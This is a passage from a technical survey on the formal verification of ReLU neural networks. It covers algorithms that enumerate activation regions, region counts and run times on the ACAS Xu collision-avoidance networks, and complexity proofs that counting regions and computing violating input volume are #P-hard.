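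A layer with weights W and biases b changes c to Wc + b and V to WV, and leaves P unchanged. The program then processes the layer's neurons one at a time. If a neuron's pre-activation can be both negative and positive on the star, the program makes two copies of the star. In one copy, it adds the inequality "the pre-activation is negative" to P and sets the neuron's row of c and V to zero. In the other, it only adds the opposite inequality. If the pre-activation has the same sign throughout the star, a single star remains.

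The earlier example on the unit square has two neurons with pre-activations x + y − 1 and x − y. On the square, x + y − 1 ranges from −1 to 1, so the program cuts the square along the diagonal x + y = 1. On each half, x − y also ranges from −1 to 1, so the program cuts both halves along the other diagonal. It ends with four stars, one for each triangular region.

At the end of any such run, each star's P is one activation region within the domain, and its c and V give the affine function on that region. Each term in the volume sum is computed from one such region and its affine function.

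To check whether a neuron changes sign on a piece, the algorithm can solve two linear programs, one for the neuron's smallest pre-activation and one for its largest. A linear program finds the smallest or largest value of a linear expression under linear inequalities, and standard solvers do this quickly. With N hidden neurons, each final region takes at most 2N linear programs, or 600 for 300 neurons. Regions that separate only at a late neuron share most of these linear programs. The square takes six, two for the first neuron and two on each half for the second.

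*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) further reduces the number of linear programs by first estimating the ranges of the pre-activations from the ranges of the variables in P. The tool can also store its pieces as ordinary polyhedra, but then each affine map takes a lot of computation, and the tool must repeatedly convert between a list of inequalities and a list of corners.

*Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo, 2023) describes a program that stores only the corners. The program maps the corners through a layer, finds which pairs are connected by an edge, and adds a new corner wherever an edge crosses a neuron's switching point. To find the edges, it solves a small mixed-integer problem for each pair of corners. A box with five inputs has 32 corners and 496 pairs, but a box with 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, which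 is too many to store.

Once the program has cut a piece in two, the halves don't affect each other, so different processors can work on them. The memory needed depends on the order in which the program processes the pieces. If it takes all pieces through one layer before starting the next, it must store every piece with its inequalities and affine map. Following one branch to the last neuron before returning to the others leaves at most one piece per neuron waiting at any time. The branches are disjoint, so the program never reaches the same region twice and doesn't need to record which regions it has visited.

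### Walking from neighbour to neighbour

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) starts from a single input. Evaluating the network there gives an activation pattern, and the pattern gives one inequality per neuron. Most of these inequalities are redundant because the others imply them. The rest define the walls of the region containing the input.

To test an inequality, the program removes it and maximises its left-hand side subject to the others. If the maximum exceeds the removed limit, the inequality is a wall. This takes at most one linear program per inequality, so up to about 300 per region for a network of 300 neurons. A bounding-box test that takes less computation could identify as many as 90% of the redundant inequalities beforehand.

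The region on the other side of a wall usually has an activation pattern that differs in one neuron. The one-input network with neurons a, b and c from the start of this reference shows how crossing a wall affects later layers. Between −1/2 and 0 only b is active, and the walls are x = −1/2 and x = 0. Crossing x = 0 turns a on and changes the pre-activation of c from −1 − 2x to 2x − 1. The program therefore has to recompute the inequality for c, and the new region ends at x = 1/2.

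Crossing from one region to the next sometimes switches several neurons at once. Suppose h₁ = max(0, x) and a later neuron computes h₂ = max(0, h₁). When x < 0, the pre-activation of h₂ is always zero. Crossing to x > 0 turns on both neurons, and a program that flipped only h₁ would require x to be both positive and not positive. Vincent and Schwager prove that the only neurons that can change at a wall are those whose inequality coincides with the wall and those whose pre-activation is zero throughout the region.

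The walk reaches every full-dimensional region in a convex domain. A straight line can join a point in any such region to a point in any other, and the line can be shifted slightly so that it crosses the walls one at a time. The regions along the line then form a chain of neighbours.

*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* organises the walk by layer. Its algorithm visits the cells made by the first layer, and inside each of them it walks through the cells made by the second, and so on. Two cells count as neighbours only if they lie in the same cell of the previous layer, so the inequalities of the current layer keep their coefficients and only one of them changes direction. For each neuron it might flip, the algorithm solves one linear program to check whether the new inequalities have a solution. It stores every pattern it has tested, including the impossible ones, so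 that it tests none twice.

A region can be reached from several neighbours, so a walk needs a record of the regions it has visited, and parallel workers have to share it. Vincent and Schwager keep only one bit per neuron in memory for each region and can write the finished polytope and its affine function to disk. For five inputs and 300 neurons, the bits take about 38 bytes per region, whereas the full list of inequalities can take up to 15,000. They argue that layer-by-layer methods need more memory and yield nothing usable if interrupted. This applies to programs that carry all pieces forward together, but not to one that finishes each branch in turn.

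If the walk is interrupted, the violating volumes of the regions visited so far still add up to a lower bound on the total, because the regions are disjoint.

### Overlapping outputs, disjoint inputs

Programs of both types often computed the set of outputs a network can produce, which is the union of the images of its regions. These images can overlap even though the regions do not. The tent map sends each half of the unit interval onto the whole interval, so the lengths of the two images add up to 2, although the set of outputs has length 1.

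Removing the overlap would still not give the violation rate, because the affine functions stretch and flatten the regions. On the unit interval, for example, the function max(0, 4x − 3) maps the first three quarters of the inputs to 0 and spreads the last quarter over all outputs from 0 to 1. If outputs above 1/2 are violations, they make up half of the output range, but only inputs above 7/8 produce them, so the violation rate is 1/8.

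The volume must therefore be measured in the input space. Vincent and Schwager's program already computes the necessary pieces when it looks for all inputs that lead to a given output polyhedron. In each region, it substitutes the region's affine function into the output inequalities and adds the resulting inequalities to those that define the region. The same step works for star sets because P still describes the original inputs.

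### ACAS Xu: how many regions to expect

ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise drones on how to avoid collisions. Its developers trained the networks to replace a lookup table that took up too much memory. Each network has five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading relative to the drone, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each and five outputs, one for each advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right.

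The theory covered so far gives widely different estimates of how many regions such a network has. The last column of the table assumes that a program takes one millisecond per region.

| Estimate for five inputs and six layers of 50 | Regions | Time at 1 ms each |
|---|---|---|
| Conceivable patterns, 2³⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 6 × 10⁷⁹ years |
| Upper bound for any weights | 1.8 × 10³⁸ | 6 × 10²⁷ years |
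| Folding construction of 2018, for the best weights | at least 2.6 × 10³² | 8 × 10²¹ years |
| Folding construction of 2014, for the best weights | at least 2.4 × 10³¹ | 8 × 10²⁰ years |
| Average-case heuristic, 300⁵/5! | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 234 days |

The upper bound is 2,369,936⁶, where 2,369,936 is the sum C(50, 0) + … + C(50, 5). The refinement by Serra and colleagues does not lower this bound, because every layer can have at least 45 active neurons in the worst case. The folding constructions multiply the number of copies by 10⁵ or 11⁵ in each of the first five layers.

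The heuristic comes from random networks, but Hanin and Rolnick's experiments suggest that training changes such counts only by a small factor. If the heuristic holds for ACAS Xu, these networks have about 21 orders of magnitude fewer regions than the folding constructions. Listing 20 billion regions would be conceivable, though the record of visited regions alone would take about 760 gigabytes.

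### ACAS Xu: how many regions programs visited

These estimates cover the whole input space, but the standard safety properties of ACAS Xu each apply to a box within it. Property 3 covers situations where the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the drone, and requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict". The output vectors that select this advisory form one polyhedron, so each region contributes a single polytope to the violating volume.

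Tran and colleagues ran their exact star-set method on all 45 networks for this property, using four processor cores. Their detailed table does not define its count of pieces, but it appears to be the number of star sets at the output, one for each activation region in the box. These are some of the entries:

| Network | Star sets | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| N₁,₁ | 70,631 | 398.5 |
| N₁,₂ | 39,529 | 205.9 |
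| N₄,₃ | 20,746 | 98.8 |
| N₅,₁ | 9,461 | 29.5 |
| N₅,₅ | 1,305 | 5.6 |
| N₁,₇ | 500 | 2.8 |
| N₅,₇ | 88 | 1.8 |

N₁,₁ has the most star sets, N₅,₇ has the fewest, and N₅,₅ has the median number. The 45 networks have 296,697 star sets in total, half of them in three networks. The full run took 1,371 seconds, and no network reached a time limit. For property 4, the total was 470 seconds. The version that stores ordinary polyhedra timed out on most networks. Tran and colleagues left properties 1 and 2 out of their comparison, partly because of the long running times.

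Three of the 45 networks violate property 3. The text of the 2020 paper swaps the labels for safe and unsafe networks, but Vincent and Schwager's results for four of the networks show the correct labels. For all three violating networks, the exact method has already found every violating polytope, so computing the violation rate would require only the volumes of at most 500 five-dimensional polytopes. Polytopes of this kind are manageable. For example, one with 20 walls has at most 272 corners.

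A yes-or-no answer can take much less work than the full list. ReluVal, a verifier that bounds the outputs on parts of the box, settled all 45 networks in 416 seconds for property 3 and 27 seconds for property 4. The approximate star-set method keeps a single star at each neuron by allowing the star to contain some impossible outputs. It took 52 seconds for property 3 but left 16 networks undecided.

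A method that walks from region to region can stop as soon as it finds a violation. On N₁,₇, Vincent and Schwager's program found one in 0.01 seconds, while a layer-by-layer method based on face lattices, which record how the faces of a polytope fit together, took 6.66 seconds. On two networks without violations, the walk had to visit every region and was about half as fast as the face-lattice method. For properties 3 and 4, the method in *Traversing the Local Polytopes* found a violation in the first region it visited for each violating network, but for property 2 it identified most of the violating networks only after traversing 10,000 regions. An exact volume sum for N₁,₇ would still have to account for all 500 regions.

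### Why the box matters

If a neuron is stable within the box, its hyperplane does not divide the box. Before traversing a cell, the algorithm in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* tests each neuron of the next layer with two linear programs, one for each side of its hyperplane. In a network with one hidden layer of N neurons, if only k hyperplanes cross the box, the worst case falls from 2ᴺ activation patterns to 2ᵏ. In deeper networks the algorithm repeats the test inside every cell, because a neuron that switches somewhere in the box may be stable in most of the cells. The cutting method gets the same benefit when a pre-activation keeps its sign throughout a star, because the star is not split.

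The same paper gives an example of a small network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 20 neurons. The square from −1 to 1 contains 91 regions, but a smaller box inside it intersects only eight.

The star-set counts also give a lower bound on the number of neurons that switch in ACAS Xu. Since k switching neurons can produce at most 2ᵏ activation patterns, at least 17 neurons must switch within the property 3 box of N₁,₁, and at least seven within that of N₅,₇. The true numbers may be higher, because the neurons' switching surfaces need not cross one another inside the box. A single layer of 25 neurons, with hyperplanes in general position, would divide five-dimensional space into 68,406 regions, which is close to the 70,631 star sets of N₁,₁, although that network has 300 neurons. The heuristic grows with the fifth power of the number of neurons, so using 300 neurons instead of 25 increases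 the estimated region count by a factor of about 250,000.

This explains how 45 networks with perhaps 20 billion regions each can take 23 minutes in total. But a property that covers most of the input space leaves far more neurons unstable. Vincent and Schwager report that networks with only a few hundred neurons can have 10⁵ to 10⁶ regions in a given input set, and that no method has been shown to estimate the number accurately without listing the regions.

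A smaller box contains fewer regions but usually has the same number of input dimensions. *Traversing the Local Polytopes* tested a classifier for 784-pixel MNIST digits with hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.01 or 0.05. Each region's volume would still be 784-dimensional in either box. The number of regions in the smaller box varied greatly between images, and 11 of 50 images had at least one misclassified variant there. In the larger box, the program often found a misclassified variant in the same region as the original image, but for some images it visited more than 10,000 regions before finding one.

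### DISCO: listing regions before verifying

Most of these programs check a property while they list regions. *DISCO Verification* (Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues, 2021) separates the two steps. Its program takes the neurons in order and keeps the linear constraints of the current branch in a stack. For each neuron, it uses a solver to check whether those constraints allow the neuron to be active and whether they allow it to be inactive. If both are possible, it copies the stack and passes one case to a new process. Once a branch reaches the last neuron, its constraints define one region, and any standard solver can check the property there. The same list of regions can be used for several properties, which would be useful for a volume sum with more than one unsafe output set.

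The test networks were small. Some learned to multiply n numbers between 0.5 and 2, using three hidden layers whose widths grew with n. Others had to detect a white pixel in the lower half of an image of up to 7 × 7 pixels, using two hidden layers.

Most of the multiplication networks had one or two orders of magnitude fewer regions than the bound taken from Hanin and Rolnick, but the counts still seemed to grow exponentially with the number of neurons. This does not contradict the polynomial formula, because every larger network also had more inputs. The simplest architecture has 2n, n and n/2 neurons in its three layers, a total of 3.5n. Putting this into the heuristic N^{n₀}/n₀! gives growth by a factor of almost 3.5e, or about 9.5, for each added input. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of extra neurons from that of extra inputs.

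Listing every region can take much longer than direct verification when the verification question is easy. For one network with five inputs, listing the regions took 381 seconds, while a mixed-integer solver answered the question in 0.1 seconds. For the image networks, listing the regions first was worthwhile. With 49 pixels, direct verification did not finish in 10,000 seconds, while DISCO took 15 seconds to list the regions and 1,393 seconds to check them.

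In that last case, the network had many inputs but only about 36 hidden neurons. Adding inputs makes each linear program somewhat larger, which solvers handle well. An exact volume sum over the same list would require the volume of a 49-dimensional polytope for each region that a violation cuts through, and the time needed to list the regions is a poor guide to how long that would take.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues also drew 10,000 uniformly random inputs for some networks and counted how many fell into each region. A region's share of the inputs estimates its share of the volume. In some of these networks, a very small number of regions contained almost 70% of the inputs. A program that measured the large regions first could quickly narrow down the violation rate. If it had covered 70% of the domain and found violations in 2% of the whole domain, the true rate would lie between 2% and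 32%. Finding the exact rate would still require measuring the many small regions.

### Training for fewer regions

The researchers then tried to reduce the number of regions by training with maximum-margin regularisation, an existing method that adds a penalty whenever a training point lies too close to the boundary of its region. This tends to push the boundaries away from the data, which can leave fewer of them in the domain.

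They report that this reduced the number of regions by one or two orders of magnitude in certain cases, at some cost in accuracy. Their table of running times is less favourable. It compares eight pairs of networks with the same architecture, each trained with and without the penalty:

| Inputs and architecture | Listing time, ordinary training | Listing time, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3, largest | 2.69 s | 1.86 s |
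| 4, middle | 0.66 s | 16.9 s |
| 4, largest | 13.1 s | 35.7 s |
| 5, simplest | 0.70 s | 3.75 s |
| 5, middle | 17.4 s | 18.8 s |
| 6, simplest | 11.6 s | 16 s |
| 7, simplest | 227 s | 15.6 s |
| 8, simplest | 27.2 s | 28.9 s |

Listing took longer in six of the eight pairs, so the penalty did not reliably make an accurate network's regions faster to enumerate. The table does not show that the penalty itself added regions, because it uses the most accurate networks, and accuracy and region count may be related. The penalty also acts near the training points, whereas a volume sum must cover the whole domain.

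### The time per region

Actual runs took longer than the assumed millisecond per region. Across the 45 networks for property 3, the star-set method took about 4.6 milliseconds per star on four cores. Vincent and Schwager ran their walk on a single core of a 2013 laptop, and it took 19.7 seconds on N₃,₈ and 31.9 seconds on N₅,₆. Tran and colleagues list 654 and 1,143 star sets for these networks, so the walk took about 30 milliseconds per region. At these rates, 20 billion regions would take three years with the star-set method and 19 years with the walk, instead of 234 days.

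Larger networks take even longer. Vincent and Schwager also studied a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway using camera images. They joined the networks for the camera, the controller and the aircraft's motion into a single network with two inputs, the aircraft's sideways position and heading. The walk found 93,298 regions in 44 hours, or 1.7 seconds per region.

Another of their experiments gives some support to the average-case theory. They trained a network with two inputs and 40 hidden neurons to predict the next state of an oscillator, and found 248 regions. Chaining ten copies to predict ten steps ahead gives a network with 400 neurons, which had 33,946 regions. The N²/2 formula predicts 100 times as many regions for ten times as many neurons, and the actual factor was 137. If each copy had cut every existing region into 248 pieces, there would have been about 10²⁴ regions.

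For this oscillator they also avoided visiting most regions. They checked from the affine functions in the one-step network's 248 regions that the network was invertible, with a continuous inverse. A chain of such networks is also invertible in this way, so any connected set of outputs comes from a connected set of inputs. The program could therefore start in a region containing some of the inputs it was looking for and move on only from regions that also contained some. It visited 2,735 of the 33,946 regions and took one minute instead of 16. The same shortcut would work for a violating volume if the network is invertible and the unsafe output set is connected, but digit classifiers with 784 inputs and ten outputs cannot be invertible.

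Parallel computers can shorten the time enumeration takes. At a millisecond per region, a thousand processors could visit 20 billion regions in under six hours if the work divides evenly. Enumeration programs from 2025 and 2026 still have the same limit as those from 2019, because a complete list takes at least one step per region. With 300 neurons and ten inputs instead of five, the heuristic gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ regions, and the thousand processors would need more than 50,000 years.

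## Complexity results, 1986–2026: counting regions and measuring volume

A method for computing the violating volume need not list the regions, as the composed tent map showed. Complexity theorists study whether any method runs in polynomial time on every network, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of bits in the input. For counting problems, the usual evidence against such a method is a proof that the problem is #P-hard. The class #P contains the problems of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly, such as the satisfying assignments of a logical formula. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P, and researchers expect no polynomial-time algorithm for it.

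A single term of the volume sum can be #P-hard to compute, and so can the number of terms. Neither fact implies the other.

### A cube cut by one half-space

Dyer and Frieze (1988), in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron*, proved that the volume of a polyhedron is as hard to compute as the permanent of a matrix, a standard #P-hard quantity. This holds whether the input lists the polyhedron's walls or its corners. As Gunluk (2026) explains in *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes*, the problem is #P-hard even for the unit cube cut by one half-space, the set of x in [0,1]ⁿ with a·x ≤ b, where the weights a are whole numbers.

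If the weights are positive, there is an exact formula:

vol{x in [0,1]ⁿ : a·x ≤ b} = (1 / (n!·a₁a₂⋯aₙ)) · Σ_S (−1)^{|S|} max(0, b − a(S))ⁿ.

Here S runs over all 2ⁿ subsets of the coordinates, and a(S) is the total weight of the coordinates in S. The formula comes from inclusion–exclusion. Without the upper limits xᵢ ≤ 1, the set would be a simplex, the n-dimensional version of a triangle, with volume bⁿ/(n!·a₁a₂⋯aₙ). The part with xᵢ > 1 is a smaller simplex of the same shape, with b − aᵢ in place of b. These parts can overlap, and the remaining terms correct for that. For weights 1, 2 and 3 and b = 3, the volume is (27 − 8 − 1)/36 = 1/2, as expected by symmetry, because b is half the total weight of 6.

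A computer evaluating a million terms per second would need 18 minutes for 30 inputs and about 36 years for 50. A cleverer algorithm could avoid some of this work, but the formula also shows why a fast one is unlikely to exist. Between two consecutive whole numbers t and t + 1, the volume multiplied by n!·a₁a₂⋯aₙ is a polynomial in b of degree at most n. Its coefficient of bⁿ is the number of even-sized subsets with a total of at most t, minus the number of odd-sized ones. Computing the volume for n + 1 values of b in the interval determines the polynomial. Subtracting the coefficient just below t from the one just above t therefore gives the number of even-sized subsets with a total of exactly t, minus the number of odd-sized ones.

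In the example, the subsets {3} and {1, 2} both total 3 and cancel each other. Adding 10 to every weight separates them, because their totals become 13 and 23. In general, adding a number larger than the sum of all weights to each weight separates the subsets by size. About 2(n + 1)² volumes then give the number of subsets with any chosen total. Counting such subsets is #P-hard, so computing the volumes is #P-hard too.

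This difficulty arises even in a network with one hidden neuron. Suppose the network outputs max(0, a·x), where the weights a are positive, and an output above b is a violation. The neuron is active everywhere in the unit cube except at the origin, so R = 1. The violating volume is 1 minus the volume of the part of the cube where a·x ≤ b. Computing it is #P-hard, even though there is only one region and nothing overlaps.

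### What makes a single volume manageable

The hardness proof needs weights with many digits. *An FPTAS for the Volume of a V-polytope* (2016) notes that dynamic programming computes the cut-cube volume in polynomial time if the weights and b are whole numbers no larger than some fixed power of n. Subsets with the same total contribute terms of the same size, so the algorithm needs to store only one signed count per total, updating the counts one weight at a time. With 784 inputs and weights between 1 and 255, there are at most 199,921 totals, compared with 2⁷⁸⁴ subsets.

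This shortcut applies to a single half-space, but a region can have a wall for every hidden neuron. Small weights no longer help when there are many walls, because Dyer and Frieze's theorem also covers polyhedra whose constraint matrices are totally unimodular. Every square submatrix of such a matrix has determinant 0, 1 or −1, so every coefficient is one of these three numbers.

When the number of dimensions is fixed, the volume can be computed in polynomial time given a list of the corners, according to the entry *Volume* in an online catalogue of polytope problems. Each corner lies on at least n walls, so a polytope with m walls has at most C(m, n) corners. A program can cut the polytope into simplices with these corners and add up their volumes, each of which is a determinant divided by n!. When the dimension is not fixed, even counting the corners is #P-complete (#P-hard and itself in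 #P), according to the same catalogue's entry *Number of Vertices*. Khachiyan proved that computing the volume is also #P-hard in this case, even if the corners are given, for the smallest convex body containing the 2n points at distance 1 along the axes and one further point.

The standard way to cut an n-dimensional cube into simplices uses n! of them, one for each ordering of the coordinates. That is 120 simplices in five dimensions, 3.6 million in ten and 1.3 trillion in fifteen. Exact methods of this kind therefore become impractical somewhere between ten and fifteen dimensions. They can handle the five inputs of ACAS Xu but not the 49 pixels of DISCO's image networks.

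For higher dimensions, Dyer, Frieze and Kannan found a randomised algorithm for approximating volume in 1989. For any ε > 0, its estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true volume with probability at least 3/4, and it runs in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. Repeating the calculation and taking the median makes failure as unlikely as desired.

The randomised methods use a chain of nested bodies, starting from one with a known volume, in which each body is at most about twice as large as the one before. A random walk inside each body produces nearly uniform points, and the share that lands in the next smaller body estimates the ratio of the two volumes. Dividing the known volume by each share in turn gives an estimate of the largest body's volume. The chain is needed because, in high dimensions, random points drawn from a surrounding box may almost never land inside the body.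 In 50 dimensions, a ball that touches every face of a cube fills only about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸ of it, but a chain of about 93 doublings is enough to get from the ball to the cube.

An algorithm may need randomness to approximate a convex body's volume efficiently if it can learn about the body only by submitting points to a black box. Lovász and Simonovits (1993) describe a proof by Bárány and Füredi that such an algorithm needs exponential time even for a very rough approximation, and Gunluk specifies that this limit applies to deterministic algorithms. The limit does not apply to polytopes given by explicit inequalities, but the known efficient methods for general polytopes still use random walks.

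Gunluk gives a deterministic approximation for the volume of a cube cut by a fixed number of constraints, where each constraint limits a sum of non-negative, non-decreasing convex functions, each of a single coordinate. Ando and Kijima had earlier solved the case of linear constraints with non-negative coefficients. For k constraints, their algorithm takes time of order (n²/ε)ᵏ⁺¹·nk log k, which grows exponentially with k. A network's regions are usually bounded by many constraints, with coefficients of both signs. Replacing xᵢ with 1 − xᵢ makes a negative coefficient positive in one inequality but may make a positive coefficient negative in another.

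Approximation suits a sum over regions because every term is non-negative, so if each term is accurate to within 1%, the total is too. Subtraction can lose this accuracy. For a classifier that is right on 99.9% of the domain, a 1% error in the correctly labelled volume is about ten times the entire violating volume. When volumes are approximate, splitting each region by which wrong label scores highest is therefore safer than subtracting the correctly labelled part.

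### Counting cells by orienting a graph

Linial proved in *Hard Enumeration Problems in Geometry and Combinatorics* (1986) that counting the cells of a hyperplane arrangement is #P-complete. The proof starts from a graph, a set of vertices with some pairs joined by edges. Each vertex v gets a coordinate x_v, and each edge between u and v gets the hyperplane x_u = x_v. Within a cell, the same end of each edge always has the larger coordinate, so we can draw an arrow towards it. The arrows cannot form a loop, because the coordinates would have to increase all the way round. Conversely, any loop-free choice of arrows fits some ordering of the coordinates and so belongs to a cell. The number of cells is therefore the number of loop-free ways to direct the edges, which is #P-complete to compute. A triangle's edges can be directed in eight ways, two of which form loops, so there are six cells.

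Stargalla and colleagues turn such an arrangement into a network with one hidden layer. Each edge becomes a neuron such as max(0, x_u − x_v), and the output is the sum of all neurons. They choose the order of each subtraction so that some input activates all neurons at once. For the triangle, the pre-activations can be x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₁ − x₃. If the third were x₃ − x₁ instead, the line x₁ = x₂ = x₃ would be an extra activation region with no volume. With the chosen order, every activation region has full dimension and no two regions have the same affine function, so all six definitions of a region give the same count. Exact counting is therefore #P-hard under all of them.

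Approximate counting might be easier. Stargalla and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the number of cells to within a polynomial factor, but they also know of no proof that such an algorithm is impossible.

In the same networks, the number of regions is hard to compute but their total volume on the unit cube is always 1, so a hard region count does not imply a hard volume. Each region contains the points of the cube whose coordinates are in an order that fits its arrows. All n! orders take up equal volumes, so a region's volume is the number of fitting orders divided by n!. For a path of three vertices, the four regions have volumes 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3. Individual volumes are also hard to compute, because Brightwell and Winkler proved that counting the fitting orders is #P-hard, a result that Lovász and Simonovits call a strong improvement on Dyer and Frieze's.

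A less trivial property can be just as easy. If we add to each neuron max(0, x_u − x_v) the opposite neuron max(0, x_v − x_u) with output weight −1, each pair contributes x_u − x_v, and the triangle's output becomes 2x₁ − 2x₃. R is unchanged and still hard to compute in general. But replacing every coordinate x with 1 − x reverses the sign of the output, so exactly half of the cube has a positive output. Merging activation regions would reveal this shortcut, because the network has only one linear region, but it would not reveal the tent map's, because the tent map's neighbouring regions always have different slopes.

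### Two or more hidden layers

Wang (2022) proved that deciding whether a deep ReLU network has more than K linear regions is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. The proof needs networks whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Stargalla and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-hard even with two hidden layers and K = 1, where the question is only whether the network has more than one region.

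They start from a logical formula in which every clause must hold. A clause is a list of literals, each a variable or its negation, and holds if at least one of them is true. Each variable becomes an input xᵢ, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause c, let s_c(x) be the sum of its literals, counting xᵢ for a variable and 1 − xᵢ for a negated one. Let D(x) be the sum, over all inputs, of the distance from xᵢ to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The network computes

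f(x) = max(0, ε − D(x) − Σ_c max(0, 1 − s_c(x))), with ε = 1/(n + 1).

The first hidden layer computes D and the clause terms, and the second takes the outer maximum. At an assignment that satisfies the formula, D and all clause terms are zero, so f equals ε. f can be positive only where D(x) is less than ε, that is, close to a corner of the cube. If that corner violates a clause, each of the clause's at most n literals is at most ε at x, so the clause's term is at least 1 − nε = ε and f is zero. The network therefore computes the constant zero if the formula is unsatisfiable, and has at least two linear regions if it is satisfiable.

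The term D rules out fractional inputs that would appear to satisfy the formula. Take all four possible clauses on two variables. No assignment satisfies them all, but at x₁ = x₂ = 1/2 every clause has a sum of 1. (The three-clause example printed in the paper is in fact satisfiable, by making x₁ false and x₂ true.)

With three or more hidden layers, a modified network has one region if the formula has no solution and at least 2ⁿ + 1 regions if it has a solution. A polynomial-time method that always approximated the number of regions within a factor smaller than 2ⁿ + 1 could therefore decide whether the formula has a solution. For two hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues sum many copies of the first network, each with its own inputs, and rule out approximation within a somewhat smaller exponential factor.

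These results concern the four definitions based on the function the network computes. They do not cover activation regions, and so do not cover R. Deciding whether a network has more than one activation region is easy, because it does whenever some first-layer neuron has a nonzero weight. Exact counting is #P-hard for R, but Stargalla and colleagues leave open whether approximating it is also hard.

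Memory is less of a problem than time. A program can go through all 2ᴺ candidate activation patterns, use linear programs to find the dimension of each pattern's region, and count the regions that qualify. It needs only polynomial space because it never stores the list. Stargalla and colleagues prove that polynomial space is enough to count activation regions, full-dimensional activation regions and affine regions. For 300 neurons, the counter fits in 301 bits, but the loop takes 2³⁰⁰ steps.

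### From counting assignments to measuring volume

Marzari and colleagues studied the violation rate itself. Their #DNN-Verification problem is to count the inputs to a network that satisfy a condition P and produce an output satisfying a condition Q, which describes the unsafe outputs. For the analysis, they assume inputs of finite precision, so that the count is a whole number. Dividing this count by the number of inputs that satisfy P gives the violation rate.

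The proof that counting violating inputs is #P-complete reuses an earlier proof that yes-or-no verification is NP-complete. The counting version of an NP-complete problem is not automatically #P-complete, so each satisfying assignment must also match exactly one violating input. The network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − s_c(x)) for each clause c, where s_c(x) is the sum of the clause's literal values, and adds the results. If every input is 0 or 1, the total equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

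Marzari and colleagues suggest that a finer grid can replace the restriction to 0 and 1, but the exact match then fails. For the single clause "x₁ or x₂", three of the four assignments are satisfying. On a grid with spacing 1/2, six of the nine points have x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, and on the continuous square these points cover half the area. Subtracting D(x) from the output restores the match on any grid that includes 0 and 1, because the total then reaches the number of clauses only at satisfying corners, but these corners have no volume on a continuous domain.

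A small change to the construction makes the proof work for volumes with a single hidden layer. On the unit cube, let

g(x) = 1/3 − D(x) − Σ_c max(0, 2/3 − s_c(x)),

and count g > 0 as a violation. Each clause mentions a variable at most once. A violation requires D(x) < 1/3, so x lies close to one corner, and every s_c differs from its value at that corner by less than 1/3. If the corner satisfies clause c, then s_c is above 2/3 and the clause's neuron is inactive. If the corner breaks the clause, s_c is below 1/3, the neuron's output is above 1/3, and g is negative. The violating set therefore consists of a small simplex at each satisfying corner, with volume 1/(3ⁿn!). If the formula has k satisfying assignments,

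violating volume = k / (3ⁿn!).

For "x₁ or x₂" this is 3/18 = 1/6. Computing the violating volume of a network with one hidden layer is therefore #P-hard, because the result gives the number of satisfying assignments. Each nonzero term of the sum is the known volume of a simplex, so the only difficulty is counting these terms. The sum for the one-neuron network had a single term, which was hard to compute.

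The violating volume of this network is also hard to approximate. It is zero if the formula has no solution and positive otherwise, so a polynomial-time method that guaranteed any fixed relative error could decide whether any given formula has a solution. Random walks can approximate the volume of one convex polytope, but they do not find the polytopes. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, reached a similar conclusion for binarised networks, which have weights of 1 and −1 and step functions instead of ReLUs. Counting the inputs of such a network that have a given property is #P-hard, and no fast randomised method can approximate the count with guaranteed relative error unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

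Ordinary random sampling can still estimate a violation rate to within, for example, one percentage point. But for a formula with 20 variables, one satisfying assignment adds only about 1.2 × 10⁻²⁸ to the rate, which is too little for any realistic sample to detect.

### Few inputs and a fixed depth

All the volume proofs so far need many inputs. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, showed that, for a fixed number of inputs, yes-or-no verification of a network with one hidden layer takes polynomial time in the number of neurons. Their algorithm lists the cells into which the neurons' hyperplanes divide the input space and solves one linear program per cell for each output constraint. For n₁ neurons and n₀ inputs, the number of linear programs is at most of order n₀²·n₁^{n₀+2}/n₀!, multiplied by the numbers of outputs and output constraints.

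The proof relies on finding the cells without testing all 2^{n₁} patterns. Avis and Fukuda had shown how to do this in polynomial time for a fixed dimension. Sleumer (1999) sped up their method by a factor of m, to time of order m|C| for m hyperplanes and |C| cells.

The same result holds for two-level lattice networks, whose output is the largest of several minima, each taken over some of N affine functions. Such a network can change its affine function only where two of the N functions are equal, so N(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes per output, or 2,016 for N = 64, are enough to contain all the boundaries between regions. In experiments with two inputs and N between 8 and 64, the time to list the cells grew polynomially, almost in proportion to the number of cells. Ferlez and Shoukry warn that this does not make every function easy to verify. A lattice network stores each distinct affine function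 separately, so rewriting one of the folded deep networks in this form can make it exponentially larger.

The volume sum can be computed the same way, with a volume calculation in place of each linear program. With n₀ fixed, each volume takes time polynomial in the number of walls, so the whole sum does too.

The argument extends to any fixed number of hidden layers L. If every layer has n neurons, Montúfar's upper bound on the number of regions grows at most like n^{n₀L}. The layer-by-layer cutting method finds these regions without testing impossible patterns. Each region is a polytope with at most Ln + 2n₀ walls, so it has at most C(Ln + 2n₀, n₀) corners. Splitting the regions by winning label multiplies their number by at most the number of labels. Every factor is polynomial in n when n₀ and L are fixed.

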